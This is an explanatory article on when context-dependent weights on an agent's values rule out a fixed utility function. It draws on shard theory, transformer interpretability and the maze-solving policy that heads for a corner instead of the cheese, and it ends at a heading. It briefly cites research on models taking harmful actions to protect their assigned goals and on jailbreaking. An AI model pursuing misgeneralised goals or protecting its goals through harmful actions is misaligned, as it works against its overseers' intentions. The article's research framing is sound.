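# Context-dependent weights on an agent's internal values, and when they rule out a fixed utility function

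## What is a fixed utility function, and how do context-dependent weights differ from one?

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe choosers such as shoppers, voters, firms and computer programs. An agent has a utility function in this sense if it chooses as though it had compared the numbers and picked the option with the highest one, whatever process produces the choice.

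Internally, many agents seem to weigh their values differently depending on context. Someone looking for a flat weighs the rent against the commute, and the commute counts for more during a rail strike. An artificial neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training rather than hand-written rules, often behaves as if it added up several influences whose strength depends on its input. A single utility function can still sometimes describe such an agent, depending on what makes the influences stronger or weaker and what the function is allowed to depend on.

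### What a fixed utility function requires

An option is anything the agent could choose, and a menu is the set of options on offer in one decision. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe the standard economic model, in which there is a finite set of options and any non-empty subset can be a menu. A choice function picks one option from each menu. A utility function fits these choices if a single ranking of the options would produce all of them.

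The ranking has to be complete, meaning that it places any two options in order or counts them as equal, and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines transitivity to mean that if an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A. With finitely many options, these two conditions are enough to assign the numbers. A cycle makes that impossible, because if an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the number for A would have to be larger than itself.

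Completeness is easier to relax than transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible. The agent may leave some pairs of options unranked, as long as the gaps could be filled without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

For a utility function to be fixed, the same ranking must also explain the agent's choices in every context. Context here means everything in the input other than the option being evaluated, including the state of the world, the other options and the wording. An agent that ranks its options one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday has no fixed utility function over them, even if neither ranking contains a cycle.

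For an agent that always takes its top option, only the order of the numbers matters. Scores of 2 and 1 describe it as well as scores of 200 and 1. Neural networks usually choose with probabilities, and then the gaps between the numbers matter too. A network that selects actions first computes a raw score for each one, its logit. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) defines logits as a model's raw outputs before softmax normalisation. Softmax is the rule that makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit:

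P(a) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score of b) over every b on the menu

When a softmax agent chooses between two options, the odds of it choosing one over the other equal the exponential of the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the odds unchanged, but doubling every score makes the agent more likely to choose the higher-scoring option. A fixed utility function for a softmax agent must therefore match the differences between scores in every context, which is much harder than matching their order.

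### A score with moving weights

Suppose an agent has several internal standards, or component values. Write v_i(a) for the score of option a by standard i, and w_i(x) for the weight of that standard in context x. The total score is

score(a, x) = sum over i of w_i(x) × v_i(a)

The agent's component values stay fixed, but their weights change with context. If the weights were fixed too, the weighted sum would be a fixed utility function, however many values it combined.

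The example throughout is a delivery robot that scores each route from 0 to 10 on speed and on safety. Route A is fast and rather risky, at (10, 4), and route B is slow and safe, at (4, 10). Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety. Route A's weighted total is then 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w, and route B's is 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w. The routes tie at w = 0.5.

| Weight on speed (w) | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A under softmax |
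|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 23% |

Changing the weights does not always reverse a ranking. The robot favours A at every weight from 0.6 to 0.9, so if it always took the top-scoring route, one ranking would cover the whole range. Under softmax, its probability of taking A rises from 77% to 99% over that range, and no single pair of scores gives both probabilities. Fixed utilities could still explain the rise if the robot had merely become more decisive, as if a common factor had multiplied all its scores. They cannot explain why B leads at a weight of 0.4, because multiplying both scores by a positive factor never changes which is higher.

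Weights also affect the choice only when the options involve a trade-off. If one route is both faster and safer than another, it scores higher at every w from 0 to 1.

The weighted-sum formula can fit any pattern of choice if the number of component values is unlimited. Each option could have its own component value, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all others, with a weight equal to whatever score the option needs in each context. The formula rules out some patterns only when the component values are few and keep their meaning from one context to the next. For example, suppose the robot can also take a third route, M, at (7, 7), which scores 7 whatever the weight. At every w either A or B scores at least 7, so M can never be the robot's clear favourite among the three. If the robot mostly took M, that would refute the account with these two values and weights that sum to one. With only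 A and B, the account is close to untestable, since some w between 0 and 1 matches nearly any odds of choosing A over B.

### State, menu and frame

The robot's weight on speed might drop from 0.7 to 0.4 for any of three reasons. They look the same in the table but have very different consequences for a fixed utility function.

The first is the state of the world. For example, when ice forms on the roads, safety counts for more. The change in weights may track something that matters to the outcome, and it is natural to treat taking route A on ice and taking it on a dry road as different options. A single function over pairs of route and road condition might then fit everything the robot does. Salant and Rubinstein make a similar point with a matchmaker who chooses a man for a particular woman. The best choice varies with the woman, but this isn't inconsistent, because each pairing is a different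 outcome. The issue for changes in the state of the world is when such a redescription is legitimate and what its drawbacks are.

The weights can also depend on the menu. Suppose the robot puts a weight of 0.7 on speed when it compares A with B, but 0.4 whenever M is one of the two routes on offer. It then prefers A to B (8.2 to 5.8), B to M (7.6 to 7) and M to A (7 to 6.4). These preferences form a cycle, even though each comparison uses a weighted sum and the roads have not changed. For a softmax agent, the related condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires that the odds between two options not depend on what else is on the menu. Weights that depend on the menu can violate this condition.

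A frame is a feature of how a decision is presented that doesn't change the options. For example, the dispatcher's message might list travel times first on one day and accident records first on the next, with the same figures. Salant and Rubinstein treat a decision as a menu paired with a frame. Their examples of frames include the order of candidates on a ballot and the option a retailer sets as the default. They use the name "salient consideration" for a chooser who has one ordering per frame and always takes the top option in the current frame's ordering. A robot that always took its top route, with weights that depended only on the frame, would fit this description. An observer can still call one option better than another if the agent takes it in every frame, but A and B stay unranked if w is above 0.5 in some frames and below 0.5 in others.

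The frame could formally be added to the description of the option, as the ice was. But "route A with the travel time listed first" is the same drive through the same streets, and a theory that counted every change of wording as a new option would never find an inconsistency. *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* (2018) proves that a decision procedure can agree with a single strict ranking only if it is extensional, meaning that two descriptions of the same menu always lead to the same choice.

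Choices that vary with the frame can still follow strict rules. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study labels such as a "best-seller" banner. In their basic model, each option has a utility u, a label adds a bonus v that is never negative, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. The model rules out, for example, a shopper who picks x when only y has a label and z when nothing does. Since x and z are unlabelled in both cases, x would need a higher u than z in the first case and a lower u in the second, but an option's u doesn't change with the labels.

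Context-dependent weights allow more changes in ranking than such bonuses do, as the robot's three routes show. If A is labeled "recommended", the ranking of B against M cannot change in Cheung and Masatlioglu's model, because neither has the label. But if the label raises the weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.7, B falls from 7.6 to 5.8 while M stays at 7, so M overtakes B. An experimenter could tell a bonus for one option from a change in weights by checking whether the ranking of the unlabeled options changes.

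### Shard theory and its "bids"

In AI research, the question of context-dependent weights came up largely through shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of how values form in the human brain. Researchers soon applied it to networks trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever computation came before a reward. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* starts from Pope and Turner's definition of a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". In other words, a shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, typically ones like those in which it led to reward before.

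*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary of the theory from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain registers the smile as a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to spend time together. This creates a "friendship-shard" that pulls the person towards the friend's company whenever the friend is nearby. The word "shard" is deliberately broader than "value". *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* explains that few people would list doughnuts among their values, but many could have a doughnut shard.

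Shard theorists describe active shards as "bidding" for actions or plans. A bid may be just a number added to a score, with no auction or negotiation involved. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a version in which each active shard gives high log-probabilities to the actions it favours, the network adds these up in its last layer, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. This matches the weighted score above if w_i(x) is how strongly the context activates shard i and v_i(a) is how far the shard favours action a. In the discussion below the post, the author concedes that this version is speculative and more specific than shard theory, which does not settle what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine.

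*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes a similar picture, in which loosely coupled circuits compete through something like a softmax, and treats it as an empirical guess. The guess would be wrong if a network instead classified its situation at the input and then computed one action, or if its circuits were too entangled to form separate shards. In either case, a weighted sum could still summarise the behaviour, but its terms would not correspond to parts of the network.

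The theory also doesn't settle how contexts combine to set a weight. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* says there is "currently no way of attaching numbers to its concepts" and tries out some numbers. In its example, one shard favours eating doughnuts and another favours staying thin. A doughnut in the room gives the doughnut shard 10 bids and the other shard 1, and a doughnut next door gives them 5 and 1. With doughnuts in both places, adding the bids gives 15 against 2, and multiplying them gives 50 against 1. The doughnut shard's share of all bids is 88% if they are added and 98% if they are multiplied. The post leaves the choice between the rules to experiment.

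Finding a shard inside a network is harder still. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes recording the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters and sorting them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into a few recurring patterns. Each pattern would then count as a shard. The paper doesn't report running this experiment.

A shard account can fail before anyone finds the circuits. In the discussion below *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, its author imagines an agent that looks for cheese in a maze, with one shard that pulls towards the cheese and another towards the upper right corner. The account fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's moves, or if the only function that does is a list of every possible situation and the agent's move in it.

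## How does a neural network add up influences, and what sets their weights?

In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, each part adds a vector to a running total, and the network computes its logits from that total. The shard theorists' picture of bids that add up in a last layer is close to this arithmetic. But a transformer that only completes sentences about capital cities does the same arithmetic, so the addition alone doesn't show that a network has values.

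### The running sum

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still study because it is easy to analyze, uses 768 numbers per token. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. Each block computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them instead of replacing them.

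Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They also show that an attention block is itself a sum of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output. After the last layer, the network divides the total by a normalising factor and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one fixed vector for each token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out the result, which in simplified notation is

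logit(a, x) = (1 / σ(x)) × sum over j of o_j(x) · u_a

In context x, part j of the network adds the vector o_j(x). A part can be a head, an MLP or a single neuron. The vector u_a is fixed for token a, and σ(x) is the normalising factor. The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

Each term in the sum is one part's direct contribution to the logit. Computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. An attention head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it draws on, so its term can be split further by token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses such a split to measure how much of a logit comes from each of two competing instructions in a prompt.

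Attribution needs a baseline, because softmax ignores any constant added to every logit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that GPT-2's raw logit for a target token is around −100, so attributing the raw logit would mostly explain an arbitrary offset. Researchers therefore usually subtract the average logit first, or compare the logits of two tokens.

### What changes with the input

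The weights w_i(x), which change with context, come from the network's activity. Engineers often call a network's trained numbers "weights" too, but those stay the same from one input to the next, so "parameters" is a better name for them.

Attention is the clearest case. At each position, a head scores the current token and those before it, and softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one. The head's parameters determine what it copies from each token and what effect the copy has, and the head adds up the copies in proportion to the shares. Suppose the delivery robot ran on a transformer, with a head that pushes towards safe routes whenever it attends to the word "ice" in the dispatcher's message. If the share on "ice" rose from 0.1 to 0.6, that push would be six times as strong.

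The shares sum to one, so extra text can also dilute them. If the message lists the available routes, adding a third could change the weight on safety in the choice between the first two. The architecture does not keep the weights independent of which options are listed.

MLPs use a different kind of weight. In the four recent models studied in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. That number is the product of two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a gate. In three of the models, the gate is g / (1 + exp(−g)), which gives 2.86 for a reading of 3 and −0.14 for a reading of −3. The gate can therefore reduce a neuron's contribution to nearly zero, whatever the other reading is.

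Mixture-of-experts models do something similar with whole blocks. For each token, a small router scores many alternative MLPs. The model runs only a few of them and multiplies their outputs by their scores, so the others have a weight of zero on that token.

The normalising factor σ(x) measures the size of the residual stream. At the output, it divides every logit by the same amount, so it makes the output probabilities more or less concentrated without changing their ranking. A large output from one part of the network increases σ(x), which shrinks the contributions of all the other parts.

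Weights inside a network can also be negative. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes a model built as an explicit weighted sum of fixed vectors, which represent the senses of each word, with weights set by the context. Negative weights made up 45% of the total weight by absolute value, and every sense had a positive weight in some contexts and a negative one in others. A shard whose weight changed sign in this way would push for an action in one situation and against it in another.

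### Why every transformer fits the formula

Let h(x) be the residual stream after the last layer and the normalising step. The logit of token a is then h(x) · u_a. Written out entry by entry, it is

logit(a, x) = sum over i of h_i(x) × u_a,i

This is the weighted score from the robot example, with h_i(x) as the weight and u_a,i as the fixed score of option a by standard i. Every transformer with a standard output layer has this form, whatever its task. On this reading, GPT-2 small would have 768 "component values", but there is no reason to think that any given one of them is something the model cares about.

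The split into weights and scores isn't unique either. As Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. At the output, any invertible matrix T will do, because

h(x) · u_a = (Tᵀh(x)) · (T⁻¹u_a)

The left and right sides have different weights and scores but identical logits. The robot's routes show how different two such descriptions can look. Instead of scoring each route by speed and safety, we can score it by the average of the two and by its tilt, which is speed minus safety, divided by two.

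| | Speed and safety | Average and tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10, 4 | 7, 3 |
| Route B | 4, 10 | 7, −3 |
| Route M | 7, 7 | 7, 0 |
| Weights when w = 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0.4 |
| Weights when w = 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1, −0.2 |

Both columns give route A a score of 8.2 when w is 0.7 and 6.4 when w is 0.4. In the first column, the robot has two values and shifts weight from one to the other. In the second, its weight on overall quality stays fixed, while its weight on speed over safety changes from positive to negative. Since all three routes average 7, the average has no effect on the softmax, and a single component value with one changing weight would explain the robot's choices equally well.

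An intervention might distinguish between the descriptions, though behaviour on these routes can't. Suppose w is 0.4, so B scores higher. If the robot has a part that supplies the speed term and an experimenter doubles its output, A rises to 10.4 and B only to 9.2, so the robot switches to A. If the robot instead has a part that supplies the tilt term, doubling its output lowers A to 5.8 and raises B to 8.2, so the robot favours B even more.

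A split is worth taking seriously if it has few terms, if those terms do the same job in contexts that weren't used to find them, and if changing one term has the predicted effect. Researchers have looked for this kind of evidence in a maze-solving network, but most of the detailed work is on language models.

### Recalled facts against the prompt

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how the language model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that some attention heads draw on the subject and raise the logits of things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Other heads draw on the relation and raise the logits of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. "Mixed" heads do both, and the MLPs mostly raise the logits of countries in general. The model answers "Italy" because all of these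 components raise its logit, even though many of them would not make it the top answer on their own.

A toy network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6 illustrates how influences add up. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant of 1.5 supports "false". Only a number divisible by both gets a total of 2 for "true", which exceeds 1.5.

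The weights in Pythia adjust only coarsely to context. Some subject heads raise the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country, and the model still answers correctly because other contributions outweigh this one. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of prompts and kept only those for which the model ranked the right answer in its top ten.

In that experiment, the influences mostly support the same answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) set two influences against each other in *Competition of Mechanisms*, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall "Apple" or copy "Google" from the prompt. Across 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer 96% of the time.

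Two of its 144 attention heads accounted for about 70% of the total contribution toward the factual answer, Apple. They attended to the word "Google" in the prompt and lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of Apple. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied those two heads' attention to that word by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. This is close to a direct test of a weight, because the edit changes only how strongly the heads act on one word, not their parameters.

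The result holds up less well outside its original setting. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small's top answer was true for only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts, even without the false statement. They reproduced the main findings after filtering the data, but in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the influence is spread over more heads in that model or the method fails to find the right ones.

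Wording mattered as much as the edit. When Dotsinski and colleagues rephrased the second sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer about 50% of the time, up from 5%, with no change to any head. The edit itself made the true answer win mainly for prompts about cars, computers and the internet, where product names such as "Honda Aviator" often contain the answer. On most other topics the copied answer still won. Heads that control the outcome for only one kind of prompt fail the test of reuse, so they are poor candidates for a general "truth" or "copying" component.

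Conflicts between two facts stored in the same model show a similar gap between synthetic and real cases. Pham (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, found that models usually resolve these conflicts in their final layers. Heads that specialise in one of the competing facts were far more common in synthetic conflicts than in real ones, and interventions were much less effective on the real ones.

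Other influences can outweigh instructions in the last few layers too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracks a word's estimated probability through a 28-layer model when the prompt forbids the word but the sentence strongly calls for it. The probability stays near zero through the first 22 layers. When the model obeys, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls, and when it disobeys, the probability keeps rising. In failures where the pull towards the word was strong, the instruction lowered the word's final probability only from 0.94 to 0.86.

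### Conflicts between values

Values differ from facts and forbidden words, even if the same arithmetic handles all three. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked for a shared structure in conflicts between ten values, including honesty, privacy, helpfulness and autonomy. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional. Another language model then scored how well each response preserved each value.

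In the simplest version of their account, each value i has a fixed number λ_i, its loading, and the network's activity in context x supplies one number z(x). The predicted margin between two values is

margin(i, j, x) = (λ_i − λ_j) × z(x)

Like the robot's tilt, this has fixed scores and one moving weight. If the loadings are real, data on other pairs should be enough to predict how the model handles, say, honesty against privacy, which would not follow if each pair had a separate detector. Che and Wu tested this on five models by withholding one pair's labels at a time. They measured the probability that the method ranks a random response that breaks the stated priority above a random one that respects it, for which guessing gives 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.81.

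They also pushed the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, along directions derived from other pairs of values. This shifted the balance between the two values in the intended direction for all eight pairs tested, by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to the pair itself shifted it by an average of 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2. Earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions linked to broad behavioural traits, also changes what models do, but does not require the directions to be built from one shared set of loadings.

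Of the studies so far, this one comes closest to meeting all three conditions, since it uses few terms, reuses them across conflicts and predicts the effects of interventions. It is more doubtful that it found ten values. The predictions work best when helpfulness or autonomy is one of the two values, and less well for conflicts among protective values such as honesty, fairness and privacy. With sparser data, the method ranked both honesty and fairness incorrectly relative to privacy. A single axis from doing what the user wants to holding back would produce much the same pattern.

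A value may also have more than one source in the network. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares values that a model expresses unprompted with the same values when a prompt asks for them. The two cases share some parts of the network, but each also uses parts of its own. The parts specific to prompted values make the model follow instructions more closely, even in distant tasks such as jailbreaking, where a user tries to get round its safety training. So a prompt that asks a model to value honesty may do more than increase its existing weight on honesty. This fits the conclusion in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) that models have structured priorities among values, but that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them.

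### When removing one part changes the others

Direct logit attribution measures only what a part of the network adds directly to the output. Later parts also read the residual stream, so changing one contribution can change others. In the Differential Backpack model, the predicted effect of removing a term matched the actual effect to numerical precision when the model was strictly linear, but the typical prediction was off by 43–48% when the model included an MLP.

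McGrath and colleagues found that when an attention layer's output is removed, later layers often change in ways that offset the loss, which researchers call self-repair. They replaced the output of one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, with its output on an unrelated prompt. A later attention layer then often contributed more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the top token lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

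Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads too, across several families of models and on ordinary text. In their example, a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes removing the head raised the logit.

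Part of the effect comes from the normalising factor. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the network divides everything else by a smaller number. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, and the head contributes 0.5 of that. If removing the head makes the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the logit falls by only about 0.2, although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

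Because of self-repair, there can be two answers to how much an influence counts. When w is 0.7, the robot's speed term adds 7 to route A's score. A network could produce this with one part that adds 10 and a later part that reads the first part's output and subtracts 30% of it. Attribution assigns 10 to the first part, but removing that part lowers the score by only 7. The weight on speed is 1 if we count only the first part as speed, and 0.7 if we count both.

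The cause of the rest of self-repair affects whether an additive account still holds. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, with later heads doing it if an earlier one has not. A later head's weight would then depend on whether an earlier head had acted, much like a switch. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the opposition is always present, as in the robot's 30% subtraction, and that removing a part merely releases it.

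To tell a switch from a standing opposition, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved those neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they take on the opposite statement. A switch would do nothing at first and then change suddenly, whereas a standing opposition should weaken in proportion to the signal.

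Of 81 later directions in the networks' activity, 68 responded reliably to the change, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. The responses were close to linear. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three settings predicted those at the settings in between, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's work. However, swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, as deleting it does.

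If these results generalise, self-repair is compatible with an additive account, provided that each influence includes the parts that routinely oppose it. The effects of changing a weight would then be predictable within the range of activity that normal inputs produce, but the lines level off beyond that range. The experiment covers only one-word verdicts on simple factual statements, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to longer answers.

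## Do trained agents have several goals whose pull depends on the situation?

At least one trained agent, a small network that steers a mouse through mazes, behaves as if it has several goals whose pull depends on the situation. It sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, appear to have been the first to locate representations of a goal inside a trained network of this kind. Features of the maze predict much of the mouse's choice, but it is harder to show that anything inside the network works as a weight on a goal.

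### Cheese or corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, by reinforcement learning. At each step, it receives an image of the whole maze and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right during training, but could be anywhere in the maze during testing.

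The mouse found the cheese almost every time in training, but in the test mazes it often ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. It could not have earned the training reward just by going to the corner, because the cheese was usually on another square of the block. One of the researchers, in a comment on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that first reported the work, takes this as evidence that the network learned several goals, not a single wrong one.

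To find out what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training block and the routes to cheese and corner split at some square (the fork). The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of features, was right 82.4% of the time using three features.

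| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right corner | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path distance from fork to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from fork to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The negative coefficients mean that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one maze from the blog post, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

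The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is theoretically more interesting, because only the number of steps would matter if the mouse put fixed values on the cheese and the corner and discounted both for delay. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still helped to predict the choice after accounting for path distance, and concluded that seeing cheese close by activates the pursuit of it.

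But the evidence for this effect is weak. The two distances are highly correlated (0.89), and leaving out either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not lower accuracy at all. Mini and colleagues also examined 13 networks trained with cheese blocks of different sizes. The coefficient on straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one, whereas the other two features had negative coefficients in all 13.

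The corner's effect is therefore better evidence against two fixed, discounted goals. But a fixed utility function could still fit it by assigning higher utility to cheese near the corner than to cheese elsewhere, as with the delivery robot's icy and dry roads.

The regression also can't distinguish a change in weight from a change in an option's score. Softmax odds depend only on the gap between two options' total scores, and either change can move that gap. When the robot's weight on speed drops from 0.7 to 0.4, route A goes from 2.4 points ahead of B to 1.2 behind. The same would happen if the weight stayed at 0.7 and roadworks cut A's speed score from 10 to about 4.9. Similarly, distance could make the mouse care less about cheese, or it could lower the score of this particular piece while the mouse cares about cheese as much as before.

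### Redirecting the mouse

Changing the network's activity gives a more direct test. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

They first replaced the activity of these channels with their activity in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

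Next, they set a single number in one of the channels to a high value, as if there were cheese at that spot. The mouse often went there, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct route to the target. Over all targets in 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

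These figures are probabilities per step, not the share of trips that succeeded. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it could recover from some mistakes. One of the researchers guessed, without calculating it, that the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left of the maze and 14% for the bottom right. Targets far from the mouse's usual path to the top right were harder to reach. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

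Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference in the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made it more likely to go to the corner. Applying both edits at once produced both effects.

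Adding the cheese vector had no effect, though it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly if the vector were a weight on cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector also didn't make the mouse avoid the corner. The cheese vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. These results fit better with a signal that there is cheese at a certain place. Subtracting that signal would hide the cheese from the network, and adding it would only duplicate information the network already has. In all but a few of the examples that Mini and colleagues compared, subtracting the vector had much the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze.

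Near the output, the network's parts look even less like separate goals. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer, where many channels tend to move the mouse in a particular direction. When channel 121 is highly active, the mouse goes up. Going up nearly always leads toward the cheese in mazes like those in training, but in other mazes it often leads toward the corner instead. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, switching this channel off raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

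The post hypothesizes that the final layers add up such pushes and the mouse moves in the direction with the highest total. This resembles the bidding in shard theory, except that the competing influences are directions ("up" and "left") rather than goals ("cheese" and "corner"). The same channel can serve either goal, depending on the maze.

### Belief or motive?

A commenter on the original blog post asked why the researchers described one of the 11 channels as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it could instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and a mouse that wanted cheese as much as before would then go to the new place.

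The delivery robot can switch routes because its component scores change, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose its weight on speed is 0.7 and an experimenter makes it believe that route B is as fast as route A. B's speed score rises from 4 to 10, which raises B's total from 5.8 to 10. That is above A's 8.2, so the robot switches to B.

One of the researchers replied that a motive to seek cheese is just a circuit that draws the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese, so changing the mouse's belief about where the cheese is counts as changing the motive. Motives must eventually break down into parts that don't look like motives. Another reply was that different channels seem to start slightly different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under its own conditions.

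The commenter accepted that motives break down into simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it may be hard to predict how it will act on a false belief, whereas changing its values should have more predictable results. The researcher agreed that this kind of editing was not a practical way to control very capable AI and said the aim was to understand how motivation is structured.

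Defining a motive as the whole circuit is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the edits changed a weight. To show that, an experimenter would have to vary the pull of the cheese while keeping its apparent location the same. The blog post describes a test close to this, in which switching off channel 55, the channel used for the single-number edits, made the mouse seek cheese slightly less. But a weaker signal about the cheese's location could have the same effect.

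*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* offers better evidence that the network processes information about cheese separately from the cheese's pull on the mouse. The study used the same network in mazes without inner walls. A simple classifier could tell without error from most layers' activity whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was. But the cheese changed the mouse's preferred direction only when the mouse was near it. In later layers, the cheese's effect on the network's activity shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

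So the network detects distant cheese without acting on it, as would be expected if the weight on cheese depended on distance. But the study didn't change the network's estimate of distance to see whether the cheese's pull changed too, and mazes without walls are very unlike those in training. The mouse's behavior in them also casts doubt on the goal of reaching the top right. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse headed reliably for the top right only when near an edge or corner, and in the middle its direction looked arbitrary. The original blog post warns that the mouse's goals are more than a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top right".

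### Is the network too simple to generalise from?

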